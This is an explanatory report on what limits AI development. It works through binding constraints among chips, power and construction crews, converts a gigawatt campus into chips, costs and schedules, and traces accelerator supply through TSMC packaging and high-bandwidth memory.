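# Chips, power and skilled workers as limits on AI development

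## What a binding constraint is and what AI developers need in order to grow

AI developers grow mainly by adding compute, meaning the computing done or available for AI. Compute comes from accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Thousands of them run together in a data centre, which needs electrical power and skilled workers. Electricians and pipefitters build the data centre, technicians keep it running, and researchers put its computing to use. Separate industries supply these inputs and expand at different speeds, so a shortage of one can leave the others unused until more of it is available.

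Economists have a small vocabulary for this situation. Before the vocabulary, some sense of scale helps.

### The size of the build-out

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts (GW) of power if they all ran at full power at once. Actual consumption was lower. For comparison, peak demand is about 31 GW in New York State and 19 GW in the Netherlands. Epoch AI multiplied the number of each type of chip by its rated power, then multiplied by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and the rest of the building.

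The same stock of chips came to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses mixed chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Chips must be installed after they are sold, so fewer were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

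Sales of AI computing power are growing fast, but more slowly than in 2023. In October 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. By Epoch AI's count, it grew roughly sixfold in 2023.

Newer totals are rougher. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, says only that AI was using "tens of gigawatts" in mid-2026. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), in *机构：预估2026年全球数据中心电力需求容量将达161GW，年增约31%* (2026), reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce of 161 GW for all the world's data centres in 2026. AI servers account for 33.4% of that, or about 54 GW, though TrendForce's method differs from Epoch AI's. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, cites a July count in which some 60 giant sites hold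 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of deployed AI compute. That implies a world total near 44 million, but the count includes sites still under construction, so the total is unreliable. The true power figure for late 2026 is probably well above 30 GW, but it is hard to be more exact.

### One developer, three inputs

Suppose a developer wants to open new capacity by a certain date. It has chips that would draw 1.2 GW. Its power connections can deliver 0.8 GW. Its building crews can finish 1.0 GW of data centre in time. Every gigawatt of running capacity needs a gigawatt's worth of each input, so the smallest number decides:

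running capacity = min(1.2, 0.8, 1.0) = 0.8 GW

Power is the *binding constraint*, meaning the limit that, if eased slightly, would let output rise at once. Chips and crews have *slack*, the part of an input that sits unused because another input is the limit. The slack is 0.4 GW of chips and 0.2 GW of crews. Buying more chips would only add to the unused stock, while one more megawatt of power would put one more megawatt of chips to work.

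| What the developer adds | Chips (GW) | Power (GW) | Crews (GW) | Runs (GW) | Needed for the next megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Power |
| 0.3 GW of chips | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Power |
| 0.2 GW of power | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Power and crews together |
| 0.4 GW of power | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Crews |
| 0.4 GW of power, 0.2 GW of crews | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | All three |

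The value of one more unit of a limited input is its *shadow price*. At the start, the shadow price of chips is zero, however much the developer paid for them, and the shadow price of power is what a running megawatt earns minus the costs still to be paid. A crude calculation shows how large the shadow price of power can be. Media reports cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on rented compute in 2025 at $16 billion, while its capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. Dividing that spending by the midpoint capacity of 1.25 GW gives about $13 million per megawatt for the year. A year of electricity for one megawatt costs less than $2 million at the 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Ostrovsky shows for average US prices. A developer with idle chips could therefore pay several times the usual price for power and still be better off, even after paying for the building.

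A shadow price holds only at the margin, however. Once the developer has added 0.2 GW of power, the crews are fully occupied, and further power alone is worth nothing. A planner who ordered 0.4 GW because the first megawatt was so valuable would leave half the order idle until more crews arrived.

Inputs that are worth more together are *complements*. The three inputs in the example are the strictest kind of complements because the developer needs them in fixed proportions. *Substitutes* can replace one another, as gas turbines at the data centre can replace a grid connection. Chips and power are also substitutes to a degree. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a developer limited to 0.8 GW can still get more compute by installing newer chips. The fixed proportions therefore hold only within one generation of hardware.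 Many pairs of inputs lie between the two extremes, and economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure where each pair falls.

*Lead time* is the time from ordering something to being able to use it. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that installing delivered hardware took about three months, and by late that year it took only weeks. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that large additions to the power supply would take three to five years from the decision to expand. Elon Musk's company xAI was one exception, using gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. But in general, a power shortage today exists because nobody ordered the needed capacity several years ago.

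The same logic applies inside a single rack of chips, where it is easier to measure. When a model answers a request, it first processes the prompt, which mostly requires arithmetic, and then produces the answer piece by piece, which mostly requires moving data to and from memory. While memory is the bottleneck, operators use some of the idle arithmetic capacity to start on the next batch of prompts. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that works this way. Up to about 870 simultaneous users, memory traffic is the limit and some arithmetic capacity sits idle. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users only slows everyone down. With prompts about three times as long, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 130 users.

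The binding constraint therefore depends on the workload as well as the equipment. It also depends on growth rates. Worldwide arithmetic capacity for this kind of work is growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, so arithmetic becomes the limit in the long run, even where memory is the limit today.

### What developers do with compute

AI developers use compute for *training*, which produces a model, and *inference*, which runs the finished model for its users. They also use *experimental compute*, which popular accounts leave out, to test research ideas. This includes small-scale trial runs, failed approaches and models that nobody releases.

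The omission is large. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. For OpenAI in 2024, the final runs came to 9.6% of about $5 billion. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed the spending. Some of the remainder paid for synthetic training data rather than experiments. The final runs' share of the actual calculation is probably higher than their share of spending, because chips stand idle more often during experiments. Three companies with wide error bars are thin evidence for any exact ratio, but the estimated share was less than a quarter for each of them.

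Inference takes much of the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, and that R&D took a larger share in 2024.

Many of the same chips can do all three jobs, so a developer short of compute has to choose among them. Chips that are serving customers, for example, can't run experiments at the same time. The choice may get harder because the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that users want seems to be growing about tenfold a year, while capacity is growing 3.4-fold, although Epoch AI calls its demand figures highly uncertain. A company can therefore run short of compute for experiments even while its total compute is growing very fast.

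### Two groups of skilled people

"Talent shortage" can refer to either of two labour markets that have little to do with each other.

One group builds and runs the facilities. It includes the skilled trades (electricians, pipefitters, line workers) and the engineers and technicians who operate data centres, power plants and chip factories. These workers, the crews in the worked example, have to be on site, and if they are missing, the data centre opens late. *Reports* (Vincent, 2026), a survey of new industry research, lists the workforce, power and community opposition among the constraints on data centre expansion, at a time when construction and investment were still accelerating.

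The other group, the researchers, decides which experiments to run, writes the training software and interprets the results. A shortage of researchers reduces what the developer learns from the compute it already has, rather than delaying a building. Developers don't need researchers and compute in fixed proportions, since a small team can run fewer and bigger experiments, but the two still seem to be complements. When Meta was recruiting top researchers in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered them "industry-leading levels of compute" as well as enormous pay, which suggests that researchers expected to be worth more with more chips.

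### Data and money

Models also need data to learn from. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that the data available by 2030 would support training runs of between 6×10²⁸ and 2×10³² operations. A run that kept to the growth trend would need about 2×10²⁹, near the bottom of that range, so data could be the limit. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also names data and energy as bottlenecks that could plausibly slow progress before 2030. Unlike the physical inputs, data can be copied to any site at almost no cost. Developers can also make more of it by running models, so a shortage of data partly becomes a need for compute.

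Money is different because developers use it to buy everything else they need. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Finance could well become the binding constraint. Until it does, even a developer with plenty of money has to wait for a chip allocation, a grid connection and a crew, and those waits make chips, power and skilled workers harder to plan for than money.

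### Limits for whom, where and by what date

Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports on an International Energy Agency study and calls power grids, rather than chips, the real bottleneck. Anson Ho and colleagues argue in a December 2025 essay, listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because what limits AI depends on the place, the period and how much developers will spend. A grid can be too slow to connect a particular site next year while the country can still generate enough electricity for AI over five years, especially if developers will pay for their own turbines.

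Whether a constraint is binding depends on whether one is considering a single developer or the whole world. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. This eased Anthropic's shortage of compute but added nothing to the world's supply, because the chips were already running. Developers that rent can grow in this way for some time, because OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's count, five hyperscalers held about 71% of it.

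Developers can grow faster than the world's supply of compute only for a limited time. Epoch AI works through a simple case in which two developers together start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world adds capacity, so whatever limits the world's supply also limits them.

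Location matters because a data centre cannot use power available only elsewhere. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the compute added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Research summarised by Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply, so the binding constraint may differ between the two countries. It can also differ within one country. In 2024 the head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, said that sites able to support a 1 GW data centre existed but that a site for 5 GW would be hard to find. A developer willing to split its work across five sites therefore faces a milder power limit than one that wants a single campus.

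Which inputs a developer can still change depends on how much time it has. Over the next three months it can do little except rent from others or move chips between uses. Over a year it can install chips already on order and perhaps bring in turbines. Over five years it can have new power stations built, so whether it still faces a shortage depends on what it ordered and when. The 2024 Epoch AI study expected power to be the first binding constraint and chip manufacturing the second, but it examined the largest training run feasible by 2030. That is of little help in judging whether a given company could open another gigawatt in Ohio by the end of 2028. The answer to that narrower question depends on how much capacity the company's chips, connected power and crews could each support there by then, and the smallest of the three amounts is the limit.

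## Converting a computing target into chips, power, workers and time

To compare chips, power and crews, a planner must first convert them to the same units. The example here uses round numbers, starting with a campus that has one gigawatt of power for the whole site, including computers, cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

### From a gigawatt to a number of chips

Only part of that gigawatt reaches the accelerators. In December 2025 Epoch AI worked out how much, using the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. For every watt the chips draw at peak, the complete servers draw 1.53 watts, because they also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking. Switches and management machines outside the servers multiply the total by 1.14. Cooling, lighting and power losses multiply it again by 1.4, a ratio that engineers call peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. The product is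 2.44, which leaves the chips with about 40% of the site's power. If each chip draws 1.2 kilowatts (kW):

1,000,000 kW × 0.40 ÷ 1.2 kW ≈ 330,000 chips

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, provides a check on these figures. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the US power industry's research institute, lists the plan as 1.2 GW and 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is 3 kW of site power per chip, or 333,000 chips per gigawatt. By late November 2026, Epoch AI put Abilene's power for computers alone at 824 megawatts (MW). Dividing this by 400,000 chips and then by the first two overheads gives 1.18 kW per chip, which supports the 1.2 kW figure too. The check is only partly independent, because Epoch AI uses some of the same ratios to estimate the site's power. Its six estimates for a single Abilene building ranged from 139 to 190 MW.

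Epoch AI rates Abilene at 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip, so the one-gigawatt campus would have roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing a target in H100-equivalents by 2.5 gives the number of chips, and allowing 3 kW per chip gives the power required. A target of one million needs 400,000 chips and 1.2 GW.

These ratios apply to only one kind of chip. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, built for Anthropic, has more power for its computers than Abilene (1,037 MW) but only 818,000 H100-equivalents, or 36% less computing per watt. Older hardware is also less efficient. According to EPRI, xAI's first Colossus cluster needed about 150 MW for 100,000 H100s, so a gigawatt of that equipment would provide about 670,000 H100-equivalents.

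### What the campus costs

Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of power for computers, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. Dividing the example campus's site power by 1.4 leaves 0.71 GW for computers, so the campus would cost about $27 billion. With a peak PUE of 1.2, Epoch AI's default for hyperscalers, the same site power can run more computers, and the cost rises to nearly $32 billion. About $30 billion is a fair planning figure for such a campus with this generation of chips.

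Published estimates are much higher, partly because they price different things. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein's $5.9 million per rack implies about 5,900 racks, or 427,000 chips, nearly 30% more than in the example campus. Bernstein thought Nvidia's estimate was for future, more expensive generations of hardware. The manufacturer Foxconn has since estimated the cost of one such generation, Vera Rubin. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* attributes $32 billion of the $47 billion to 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each.

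Bernstein's breakdown shows where the money goes. Applied to a $30 billion campus, its approximate shares come out as follows.

| Item | Share of capital cost | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 39% | $11.7 billion |
| Networking | 13% | $3.9 billion |
| Generators and turbines | 6% | $1.8 billion |
| Transformers | 5% | $1.5 billion |
| Backup power supplies | 4% | $1.2 billion |
| Cooling | 4% | $1.2 billion |
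| Ordinary processors | 3% | $0.9 billion |
| The rest, including the buildings | 26% | $7.8 billion |

Electricity is a running cost, so comparing it with chips means spreading the price of the chips over their life. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) says that AI chips cost roughly ten times as much as power. A separate annual cost model from Epoch AI, for one gigawatt of computers, makes it possible to test that. Recovering the $26 billion for servers and networks takes about 24% of the price each year, or $6.2 billion. The electricity bill is:

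1 GW × 1.14 (average PUE) × 0.71 (utilisation) × 8,760 hours × 8.34 cents per kWh ≈ $0.59 billion

The ratio of hardware cost to electricity cost is 10.6, but this includes whole servers and networks, not just chips, and depends on cheap electricity. Bernstein assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a site that always runs at full power, which gives an electricity bill of $1.3 billion and a ratio just under five. Foxconn puts hardware depreciation at six times the power bill. A range of five to ten is therefore a safer estimate than ten.

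Even so, developers can afford expensive power. In Epoch AI's model, tripling the electricity price adds about $1.2 billion to a total annual cost of $8.5 billion, while cutting the assumed life of the computers to three years adds more than $4 billion. A developer therefore has much more reason to worry about how long its chips stay useful than about the price of electricity. These cost figures don't show how soon the power can be delivered.

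### Workers

A developer can roughly estimate the size of the building crew from the construction budget, which is about $8.6 billion for the example campus. Suppose that 15% to 25% of the budget pays people working on the site and that each worker costs $150,000 a year, including overtime and lodging. These figures are assumptions chosen to show the method. They give 8,600 to 14,300 worker-years, or an average crew of 4,300 to 7,200 over two years. Crews grow when electricians and pipefitters fit out several buildings at once. If the peak crew is 50% larger than the average, it has between 6,500 and 11,000 people. Doing the same work in one year would take about twice as many, if that many are available.

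The permanent staff is far smaller. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a gigawatt data centre costs $0.9 billion a year to run. Scaled down to the example campus and excluding electricity, that is about $220 million a year for maintenance, taxes, water, land and wages. If all of it went on wages of $100,000 per person, the campus could employ 2,200 people, but a few hundred is more likely. Bernstein's figure of 8 to 10 people for a 20 GW complex can't be a full count, since each person would look after more than half a million chips.

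### The schedule and its critical path

The chart below starts when the developer decides to build and places its orders. Each character stands for one month.

```
Month                       0     6     12    18    24    30    36    42    48
Land, permits, design       ======
First building to roof            =======
First building fit-out                   =====
Remaining buildings                           =============
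Chip deliveries                            ================
Small gas turbines          ========================
Large gas turbines          ================================================
```

Some of these durations rest on evidence, but the six months for land and permits and the seven months to the first roof are assumptions. Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for interior work, racks and networks. The 13 months for the remaining buildings are based on Abilene, which went from about 130,000 H100-equivalents in late September 2025 to about a million by the start of November 2026, according to Epoch AI's dataset of site capacities. Epoch AI's essay on power gives 18 to 24 months from order to operation for small gas turbines and 36 to 48 months for large combined-cycle plants. The chart shows the slow end of each range.

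The *critical path* is the longest chain of stages that must follow one another, and its length sets the finishing date. With small turbines, the chain runs through land, the first building, its fit-out and the remaining buildings, and it ends in month 31. The turbines are ready by month 24, seven months before that, so getting them sooner would not open the campus any earlier. Saving a month on permits would open it a month earlier. If the developer orders a large gas plant instead, power becomes the critical path and the finished buildings could be without power until month 48. A grid connection would need its own row, whose length would depend heavily on the location.

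Adding crews helps only while the buildings are on the critical path. If extra workers cut the last building stage from 13 months to 6, the buildings and the small turbines would both be ready in month 24. To finish any earlier, the developer would have to speed up both.

Chips shouldn't arrive much before there is somewhere to run them. The campus's servers and networks cost about $18.6 billion. At 24% a year, keeping all of them in storage would cost about $370 million a month.

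The example takes 25 months from breaking ground to a full gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found a range of 1 to 3.6 years. The low end was xAI's projection that Colossus 2, its second Memphis site, would reach a gigawatt in 12 months, by February 2026. That April, the site had about 560,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly two-thirds of a gigawatt by the conversion above. A planner who copies the fastest announced schedule will probably miss it.

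### Growth in computing, power and efficiency

The conversion also works for growth rates. Computing equals power multiplied by computing per watt, so the yearly growth factors multiply as well:

growth in computing = growth in power × growth in computing per watt

Epoch AI's 2026 series for the largest single sites can be used to check how fast computing per watt is growing. The record for computing at one site has doubled every 7 months since August 2024 (3.3-fold a year), and the record for power available to computers has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024 (2.3-fold a year). Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives 1.43, so computing per watt should have grown by about 43% a year. This is close to the roughly 40% a year that Epoch AI measured for AI hardware in general.

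The close match is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI derives most of its computing figures from each site's power and the efficiency of the chips it probably holds, so the figures already reflect the efficiency trend. The power and computing records can also belong to different sites. In early November 2026, New Carlisle had the most power, but Abilene had more computing. Finally, the computing trend is based on ten observations. When Epoch AI varied the data within its margins of error, the middle 90% of results ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold growth a year. With power growth held at 2.3-fold a year, efficiency growth could be anywhere from zero to about 120% a year.

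An older dataset implies a smaller efficiency gain of 25% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months, or grown 2.5-fold a year, and ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports from the same research that their power needs were doubling annually. EPRI assumes gains of 33% to 52% in its forecasts. About 40% is a reasonable planning figure, but a plan is more robust if it also works at 25%.

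If computing per watt improves 40% a year, a developer that wants to triple its computing in a year needs 2.1 times the power. A developer limited to one gigawatt could roughly double its computing in two years by replacing every chip, but it would have to buy a second set of servers.

### Where the conversion goes wrong

Announcements are the least reliable starting point. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counted 181 GW of data centres above 100 MW proposed in 2025 alone, twice the 2024 figure. The institute, which certifies data centres, expects half of such proposals to go ahead and half of those to reach their planned power, so it counts on 25% of the total. This leaves out the capacity of sites that open smaller than planned. If those sites reached half their planned power on average, the figure would be about 38%. Planners also need a date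 for each capacity figure, because some of the capacity is due years later. In April 2026, OpenAI's Stargate programme had 0.3 GW operating and was projected to have more than 9 GW by 2029.

People also say "a gigawatt" without saying whether they mean the whole site or only its computers. The 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 GW for computers and 20.4 GW for the whole sites. With the overheads used here, a gigawatt supports 330,000–340,000 chips if it covers the whole site and about 480,000 if it covers only the computers. A planner who confuses the two will order about 40% too many chips or about 30% too few.

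Epoch AI puts average use at 60% to 80% of capacity, so the campus would consume 5.3 to 7 terawatt-hours a year, rather than the 8.8 it would consume running constantly at full capacity. The energy bill should be estimated from the lower range, but the grid connection and turbines still have to cover peak demand.

Chip counts can be ambiguous because a GB200 contains two GPUs, and industry sources use the name for either the pair or a single GPU. Nvidia's data sheets also normally quote speeds that rely on sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic, and these are double the speeds that most work can use. Mistaking single GPUs for pairs and using the sparse speeds would together overstate a site's computing capacity fourfold.

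Real training runs fall short of even the correct peak because they lose time while data moves between chips. The campus's 850,000 H100-equivalents could in theory perform 1.7×10²¹ operations a second, or 1.3×10²⁸ in 90 days. At 40% of peak, an assumed but ordinary rate, a 90-day run would perform about 5×10²⁷ operations, which is still about 13 times EPRI's estimate for xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025.

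Chip failures also waste power. When one chip fails, a large training run may have to stop, restart from its last saved state and repeat work. Cawley (2026), in *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*, reports Nvidia's claim that failures and restarts consume 10% of the power and that as little as 60% does useful AI work. Nvidia sells the equipment and has an interest in how buyers measure waste, so its figures need checking against a site's own logs. A 10% loss would waste nine days' worth of electricity in a 90-day run. The 60% figure probably includes some of the cooling and power losses already in the 1.4 overhead, so applying both in full would count those losses twice.

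## Estimating how many AI chips will be available

The example campus needs about 330,000 accelerators over 16 months. Its developer would order them from one of a handful of chip designers, nearly all of which depend on the same few factories. To estimate the world's supply, a planner has to know what each factory contributes and how quickly it can expand.

### From the lithography machine to the rack

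Chip factories print circuits on round silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other companies, uses these machines to print most of the world's AI processors. The industry labels successive generations of its technology 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has 85% to 95% of world capacity at 5 nm and below.

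SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Advanced packaging joins the memory to the processor. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the two sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. The finished package goes onto a substrate, a small, dense circuit board. Companies such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) then build these parts into servers and racks.

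| Step | Main suppliers | How quickly supply can grow |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML alone | From about 70 a year to about 100 by 2030 |
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC (about 90%), Samsung, Intel | Five to seven years for a new generation, under two for another factory of an existing one |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Two years or more for a new factory |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | At least seven to nine months for equipment alone |
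| Substrates | Ibiden, Unimicron and other specialists | About two years for a new plant |
| Rack assembly | Hon Hai, Quanta, Wistron | Months |

The wafer figures are based on TSMC's statements, while the times for memory, substrates and assembly are rough industry norms. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that developing a new generation, building capacity for it and reaching full output takes five to seven years. Adding capacity for an existing generation is faster. In the October call, transcribed in 张's *台积电法说会*, TSMC announced an extra 3 nm factory in Tainan that should start volume production in the first half of 2028. Much of that time goes to fitting out the factory. TSMC's second Arizona factory has already been built, but its 3 nm production will start only in the third quarter of 2027.

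Shortages of cheaper parts can also delay a rack. In July, Wei said that power-management chips, which factories make with decades-old technology, were in short supply because AI data centres need so many of them. The machines that test finished chips were also in short supply.

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon all depend on TSMC for processor wafers and packaging, so a company that designs its own accelerator still has to compete for TSMC's capacity. Ordinary processors also use some of that capacity. AI agents have revived demand for them in data centres, and Wei said that almost all their designers were TSMC customers, whichever architecture they used.

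### From packaging wafers to accelerators

Packaging is a convenient place to count accelerators, because virtually every high-end one passes through CoWoS and few other products do. TSMC doesn't publish its capacity. Epoch AI collected analysts' figures for the end of each year:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
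| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that accelerators enter packaging about eight weeks before they are sold. Those sold in 2026 therefore entered packaging between roughly November 2025 and October 2026. If packaging capacity grew steadily, it averaged about 80,000 wafers a month over that period.

The number of packages per wafer depends on their size. Engineers measure size in reticles, the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once (858 square millimetres). A package like Nvidia's Blackwell, with two processor dies, takes up about 3.3 reticles, or a square 53 millimetres on a side, and 16 such squares fit on a wafer. Suppose also that 95% of the packages work and that accelerators get 85% of the capacity. The yield is an assumption. The 85% is the top of the range in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) for the four largest US designers,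 though another Epoch AI estimate, measured by value, exceeds 90%. Then:

80,000 wafers × 12 months × 0.85 × 16 packages × 0.95 ≈ 12.4 million accelerators

At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, that is 31 million H100-equivalents for 2026. Sales data give a similar figure. If designers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they sold roughly 13 million in 2025 and will sell about 33 million in 2026.

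The agreement is partly luck. Uncertainty in capacity alone moves the result by about 9% either way, and package size matters more. TSMC said in October that it was mass-producing five-reticle packages, of which only 10 to 12 fit on a wafer. If every accelerator were that large, the same wafers would yield 8 to 9 million. But bigger packages hold more computing power, so the total in H100-equivalents would fall by less, if at all.

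Google's TPUs allow another check. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce them, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. If the TPU packages were the size of Blackwell's, they took about 17,500 wafers a month, or a fifth of TSMC's packaging capacity at the time. That share is plausible for a large rival to Nvidia.

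The same data show why one designer's shipments are a poor guide to world supply. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs than in the previous quarter, while TSMC's packaging capacity probably grew by less than 10%. Most of the increase must have come from Broadcom getting a larger share of that capacity or shipping chips that were packaged earlier. The total computing power shipped doubled, so the average chip was about a fifth more powerful. One likely reason is the newer TPU 8i, which Broadcom began shipping in its fiscal third quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

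H100-equivalents don't account for differences in memory, so Epoch AI considers them most accurate for training. Two sets of chips with the same total could serve quite different numbers of users.

The evidence for 2027 is thinner. Chen (2026) reports market talk that capacity will reach at least 200,000 wafers a month, in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. If capacity rose steadily to that level by December 2027, the year's sales could reach 16 to 21 million accelerators, assuming 12 to 16 packages per wafer. But in July TSMC had not decided which equipment makers would get its orders, and delivery takes at least seven to nine months. The estimate also assumes that there will be enough processors and memory to fill the packages.

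### Which step has been scarcest

Epoch AI describes processor wafers, packaging and HBM as all in tight supply since 2023, but the main constraint has changed. Packaging was the tightest in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four largest US designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the main constraint as designers bought more accelerators and put more memory in each. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200. By the second half of 2025, the four designers were consuming nearly all the world's HBM, even though export controls had removed Chinese buyers.

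Processor wafers were easier to get. The four designers used about 11% of the leading-edge supply in 2024 and 2025. In 2025, that was about 420,000 of the 3.8 million wafers that Epoch AI's figures imply. Makers of phones and PCs used much of the rest, so an AI company could get more by outbidding them. That is getting harder as new accelerators, such as Nvidia's Rubin, move to 3 nm. By April, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) was describing 3 nm capacity as fiercely contested, and the CoWoS shortage had spread to packaging equipment, substrates and materials.

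| Year | Scarcest step in making accelerators |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Packaging |
| 2024 | Packaging |
| 2025 | Packaging at first, then HBM |
| 2026 | HBM, 3 nm wafers and packaging, with no clear order |

The table's entry for 2023 relies on Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In show notes reposted by xskill, he identifies the limits as CoWoS in 2023, data centres and power in 2024–25, and chip factories from 2026. His answer for 2024–25 differs from the table because he was comparing chips with everything else a data centre needs.

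TSMC's statements also leave the order of the bottlenecks in 2026 unclear. In January its managers said the main bottleneck for AI was TSMC's own wafers, not power, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In July Wei said that packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found that 3nm wafers, 2nm wafers and CoWoS packaging were all short in September.

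The size of the shortage is uncertain too. An analyst on the July call suggested that demand for 3 nm and newer wafers was 30% to 50% above supply. Wei gave no figure but called the gap very big. In October TSMC predicted that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, even after allowing for its customers' finances and power supply (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). Wei said the same day that he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). On 23 November, after a sharp fall in AI shares, DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) still described advanced capacity as short of demand.

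TSMC gains when customers believe that capacity is scarce, so its spending is better evidence than its statements. It has budgeted $60–64 billion for factories and equipment in 2026, up from $52–56 billion in January, though Wei attributed part of the increase to higher equipment prices. It has nearly 20 factories under construction. Over the next several years it plans 13 factories in Taiwan for leading-edge chips and packaging, and five or six abroad. It expects its annual 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027. For 3 nm, it plans new production in Tainan in the first half of 2027 and again in the first half of 2028, in Arizona in late 2027 and in Japan in 2028. It is also converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm.

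Memory will probably stay scarce for just as long. Epoch AI expects the HBM bottleneck to last through 2027, with all three suppliers effectively sold out. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. The HBM market roughly doubled in 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion, and HBM's share of accelerator component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

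Memory prices are high across the wider market, a sign of tight supply. Wei mentioned a memory company with a gross margin of 86%, compared with 67.7% at TSMC. Higher component prices have reduced demand for consumer electronics, and Wei expected PC makers to use less memory. Patel estimated that memory would take up 30% of the largest technology companies' capital spending in 2026, according to LongPort.

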